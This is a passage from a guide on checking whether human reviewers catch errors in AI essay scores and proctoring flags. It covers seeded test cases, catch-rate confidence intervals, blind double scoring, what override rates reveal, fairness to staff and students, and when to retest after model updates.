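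The plan's error rate is unrealistic. A tenth of the AI's scores are wrong, which may make reviewers more alert than they would be at the normal rate of 4%. At that rate, each scorer would have to read 500 essays to see 20 errors, which would take about 33 hours at four minutes each. The plan already takes 400 hours of reading. A school can't spare that much time, but it can ask the vendor for results from a similar test with teachers like its own, and run the five-person test itself in an afternoon.

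### How much a catch rate can prove

If a scorer catches 24 of 30 seeded errors, her catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%. In the long run, she might miss anywhere from one error in ten to more than one in three.

Even if she misses none of the 30 errors, her true miss rate could be near 10%, because a scorer who misses a tenth of errors has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of catching 30 in a row. As a rule of thumb, when a scorer misses nothing, the highest plausible miss rate is about three divided by the number of errors.

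Pooling reviewers may narrow the interval only slightly, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The 15 scorers in the example caught 240 of 300 errors. If every reading were independent, the interval would be about 75% to 84%. But suppose 12 of the scorers each caught 18 of their 20 errors, and the other three each caught only eight. The total is still 240. If the analyst treats each scorer's rate as a single observation, the interval is about 69% to 91%, not much narrower than the one from 30 errors.

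The pooled figure also doesn't show that three scorers miss most of the mistakes they see. Everyone read the same 20 seeded essays, so the test gives little evidence about mistakes those essays don't contain. A testing body that wants a more precise estimate should therefore add scorers and vary the essays between them before giving each scorer more to read.

### Seeding live work

Exam boards already check human markers by seeding their work with answers that have an agreed mark. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes the practice at four boards, three in England and one in Wales. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The software then places these seeds among an examiner's ordinary work, typically at a rate of about 5%. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds and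 can't see their definitive marks. If her mark is too far from the definitive one, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking. The student gets the definitive mark regardless of hers.

Seeding is routine and done on a large scale. Rhead and colleagues analysed data that included about 11.8 million seeded items. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) confirms that most exam boards in England still use seeds for on-screen marking. American testing companies call seeds validity responses.

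These seeds only show whether a scorer can apply the rubric unaided. A scorer who sees the AI's scores needs some seeds with a wrong AI score and some with a right one, as in a qualifying test. Nobody appears to have tested this adaptation in schools.

As in the training course, the wrong scores should be real mistakes by the software in use. A random sample that people scored without seeing the AI's scores will give a fairer mixture of mistakes than past overrides, which include only the errors that reviewers caught. Seeded cases for proctors should include recordings of cheating that the software did not flag.

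Flawed seeds make the measurements unreliable. Rhead and colleagues point out that the definitive mark may be wrong if most examiners give a different one. Examiners may also remember a seed they have already seen. A board could also improve its figures by removing the seeds that examiners often mark incorrectly, even though those may be the most useful.

#### Blind double scoring

In blind double scoring, two people score the same work without seeing each other's scores. In 2017, Massachusetts required this for 10% of responses in grades three to eight and for all high-school responses, according to the scoring rules in MCAS (2018). If the two scores differed by more than a point, a senior scorer decided the final score.

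Two people who agree on a score are consistent, but the score can still be wrong. Measurement Incorporated, a scoring contractor, argues in *The Quest for Consistency* that validity responses are the best way to check accuracy. But double scoring can expose kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

Having a second person score a random sample of essays can show whether the AI's score influences scorers, provided the second scorer doesn't see it. Suppose first scorers, who see the AI's score, give the same score on 92% of the sample, while second scorers match it on only 75%. The first scorers are probably following the AI. That may have led them to better scores, so a panel then has to score the essays on which the two groups differ.

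#### Time per decision

Software can record how long a reviewer keeps each essay open. At 250 words a minute, a 600-word essay takes more than two minutes to read, so a scorer who accepts the AI's score after 20 seconds hasn't read the whole essay. Managers should treat very short times as a reason to look at a scorer's seeds, but they should never treat long times as evidence of care, because the scorer may have left the essay open while doing something else.

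### What a low override rate means

Suppose reviewers in two schools each check 1,000 AI scores and change 18 of them, all correctly. Both schools have an override rate of 1.8%.

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores | 20 | 90 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 20% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong scores left | 2 | 72 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 30 | 27 | 6 |

Two schools can have similarly low override rates for different reasons. One may have an accurate system and attentive reviewers, while the other has a less accurate system and reviewers who accept most of what they see. Schools can detect the difference by planting cases with known AI errors among those being reviewed and counting how many the reviewers correct.

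The seeds also give a rough estimate of the errors that remain. School B's manager divides the 18 overrides by the 20% catch rate and estimates 90 wrong scores, with 72 of them still uncorrected. With only 30 seeds, the true total could be from about 50 to 190. The estimate will also be off if the seeds are easier or harder to catch than the AI's real errors, or if some of the 18 overrides were mistakes.

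A school may need such evidence for legal reasons. In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), these reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated. A reviewer at School A could point to her 27 seeds as evidence, but a reviewer at School B could not.

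#### Breaking the rate down

A manager should count the scores reviewers raise separately from those they lower, because the changes can cancel out in an average. For comparison, figures from Rhead and colleagues show that human examiners were too severe on about 2.7% of the 2.2 million physics seeds that exam boards recorded in 2015, and too generous on about 2.6%. Most of the seeds were short questions. If reviewers of AI scores raise 60 and lower two, either the AI is harsh or the reviewers don't like taking points away. Seeds with scores set too high would show which, because reluctant reviewers would leave them uncorrected.

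Differences in override rates between student groups are ambiguous. If reviewers raise 6% of the scores for English learners and 2% of the others, the AI may be too strict with English learners, or the reviewers may be too lenient with them. To find out which, a panel can score a sample from both groups without seeing the students' group or the earlier scores. In a class with 50 English learners, 6% is only three essays, so a single school should combine data from several terms before drawing a conclusion.

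A reviewer who overrides AI scores far more often than her colleagues may be applying the rubric carelessly, or she may be the only one reading the essays. If she catches most of the wrong scores planted as a test and leaves the correct ones alone, the manager should check whether her colleagues are accepting scores without reading the essays.

### Fairness to reviewers and students

#### Deception

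Seeding works only if reviewers can't tell which essays are seeds, but a school can still be open about using them. The testing company Pearson tells its scorers in *Understanding Validity* that some responses are there to check their scoring and look like any others. A school can likewise tell staff how often seeds appear and what happens after a miss, and show them each seed once they have scored it and won't see it again. Reviewers may read more carefully when they know seeds are present, which is a benefit as long as the seeding continues.

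In *Human review*, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful. It also tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. Otherwise, a failed test may only show that reviewers have too many cases to check properly.

#### Surveillance

Managers can end up using seeded errors and timing logs to police staff. Pearson's software may lock out a scorer who misses a certain number of validity responses until an administrator restores her account. Small samples make automatic penalties unfair. If 20 good scorers each catch 80% of errors in the long run, two or three of them would catch six or fewer of ten seeded errors by bad luck.

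A first poor result should lead to a conversation and more seeds. The school should agree with staff or their union on who sees individual results, how long it keeps them and whether they can affect pay. Managers can use pooled results without names to judge the screen. They shouldn't collect keystrokes or webcam images, which would add little to what the seeds show.

#### Workload

At a 5% rate, a scorer who reads 100 essays a day spends about 20 minutes on five seeds. The employer should count that time towards her quota. She will see 30 seeds with wrong AI scores in six working days if every seed has one, or in twelve days if half do. A testing body can use a higher rate at first and lower it later. Under the 2017 MCAS rules, each scorer's first full day included ten pre-scored responses.

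A teacher who works alone has no one to plant wrong AI scores among her essays to test whether she catches them. She can ask a colleague to mark five essays from each class without seeing the AI's scores or hers, and do the same for the colleague. Five essays are too few to measure how often she catches the AI's errors, but a large difference between the two teachers' scores on even one essay is worth discussing.

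#### Effects on students

No student should receive a score that a reviewer gave to a seed. The exam boards avoid this by giving the student the definitive mark instead. A school can use copies of old, anonymous work as seeds and have the software keep their scores out of the gradebook. Misconduct flags need more care, because an officer who believes a seeded flag might write to a real student. Seeded flags should go in a closed practice queue that uses invented students and cannot send messages outside the system.

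When a reviewer fails on her seeded responses, the students whose real work she has just scored also need protection. The MCAS rules required scorers to match the agreed score on at least 70% of responses and come within one point on at least 90%. If a scorer was still below that standard at the end of the day, supervisors cancelled her scores for that shift and gave the responses to other scorers.

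### When to test again

The FDA advises manufacturers who modify a device to identify which of the user's tasks the change affects, directly or indirectly, so that the new test can cover only those tasks. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which the information manufacturers send to the agency depends on whether a change adds or affects a critical task (one where a mistake could cause serious harm). A school can use the same approach to decide what to retest when an AI tool changes.

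| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run it on a fixed set of essays with agreed scores. Repeat the final test if its errors have changed |
| New wording or layout for a score or flag | Repeat the five-person test, then test the affected tasks with seeds |
| New rubric or type of question | Check the AI on new essays, then repeat the final test with them |
| New group of reviewers | Test at least 15 people from that group |
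| Falling catch rate in live work | Interview reviewers about their misses, check the workload, then test the remedy |

A new model version can be as accurate as the old one but make different mistakes, which changes the reviewers' task. Suppose each version gets 20 of 500 essays wrong, so both are 96% accurate. The old version scored ten too harshly and ten too leniently, but the new one scores 18 too harshly and two too leniently. If reviewers are worse at correcting harsh scores, as the Greek teachers were when they believed that an AI had given the scores, more students will keep a wrong score. The old seeds wouldn't reveal this, because half of them are lenient, so the manager has to replace them with the new version's mistakes.

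A school can retest an AI tool after an update only if it knows that the model has changed, and vendors can update a model without altering anything on the screen. The contract should require notice before each update and let the school keep the old version until it has finished testing. A school without such a contract can run the same set of test cases every month and compare the scores with the previous month's.
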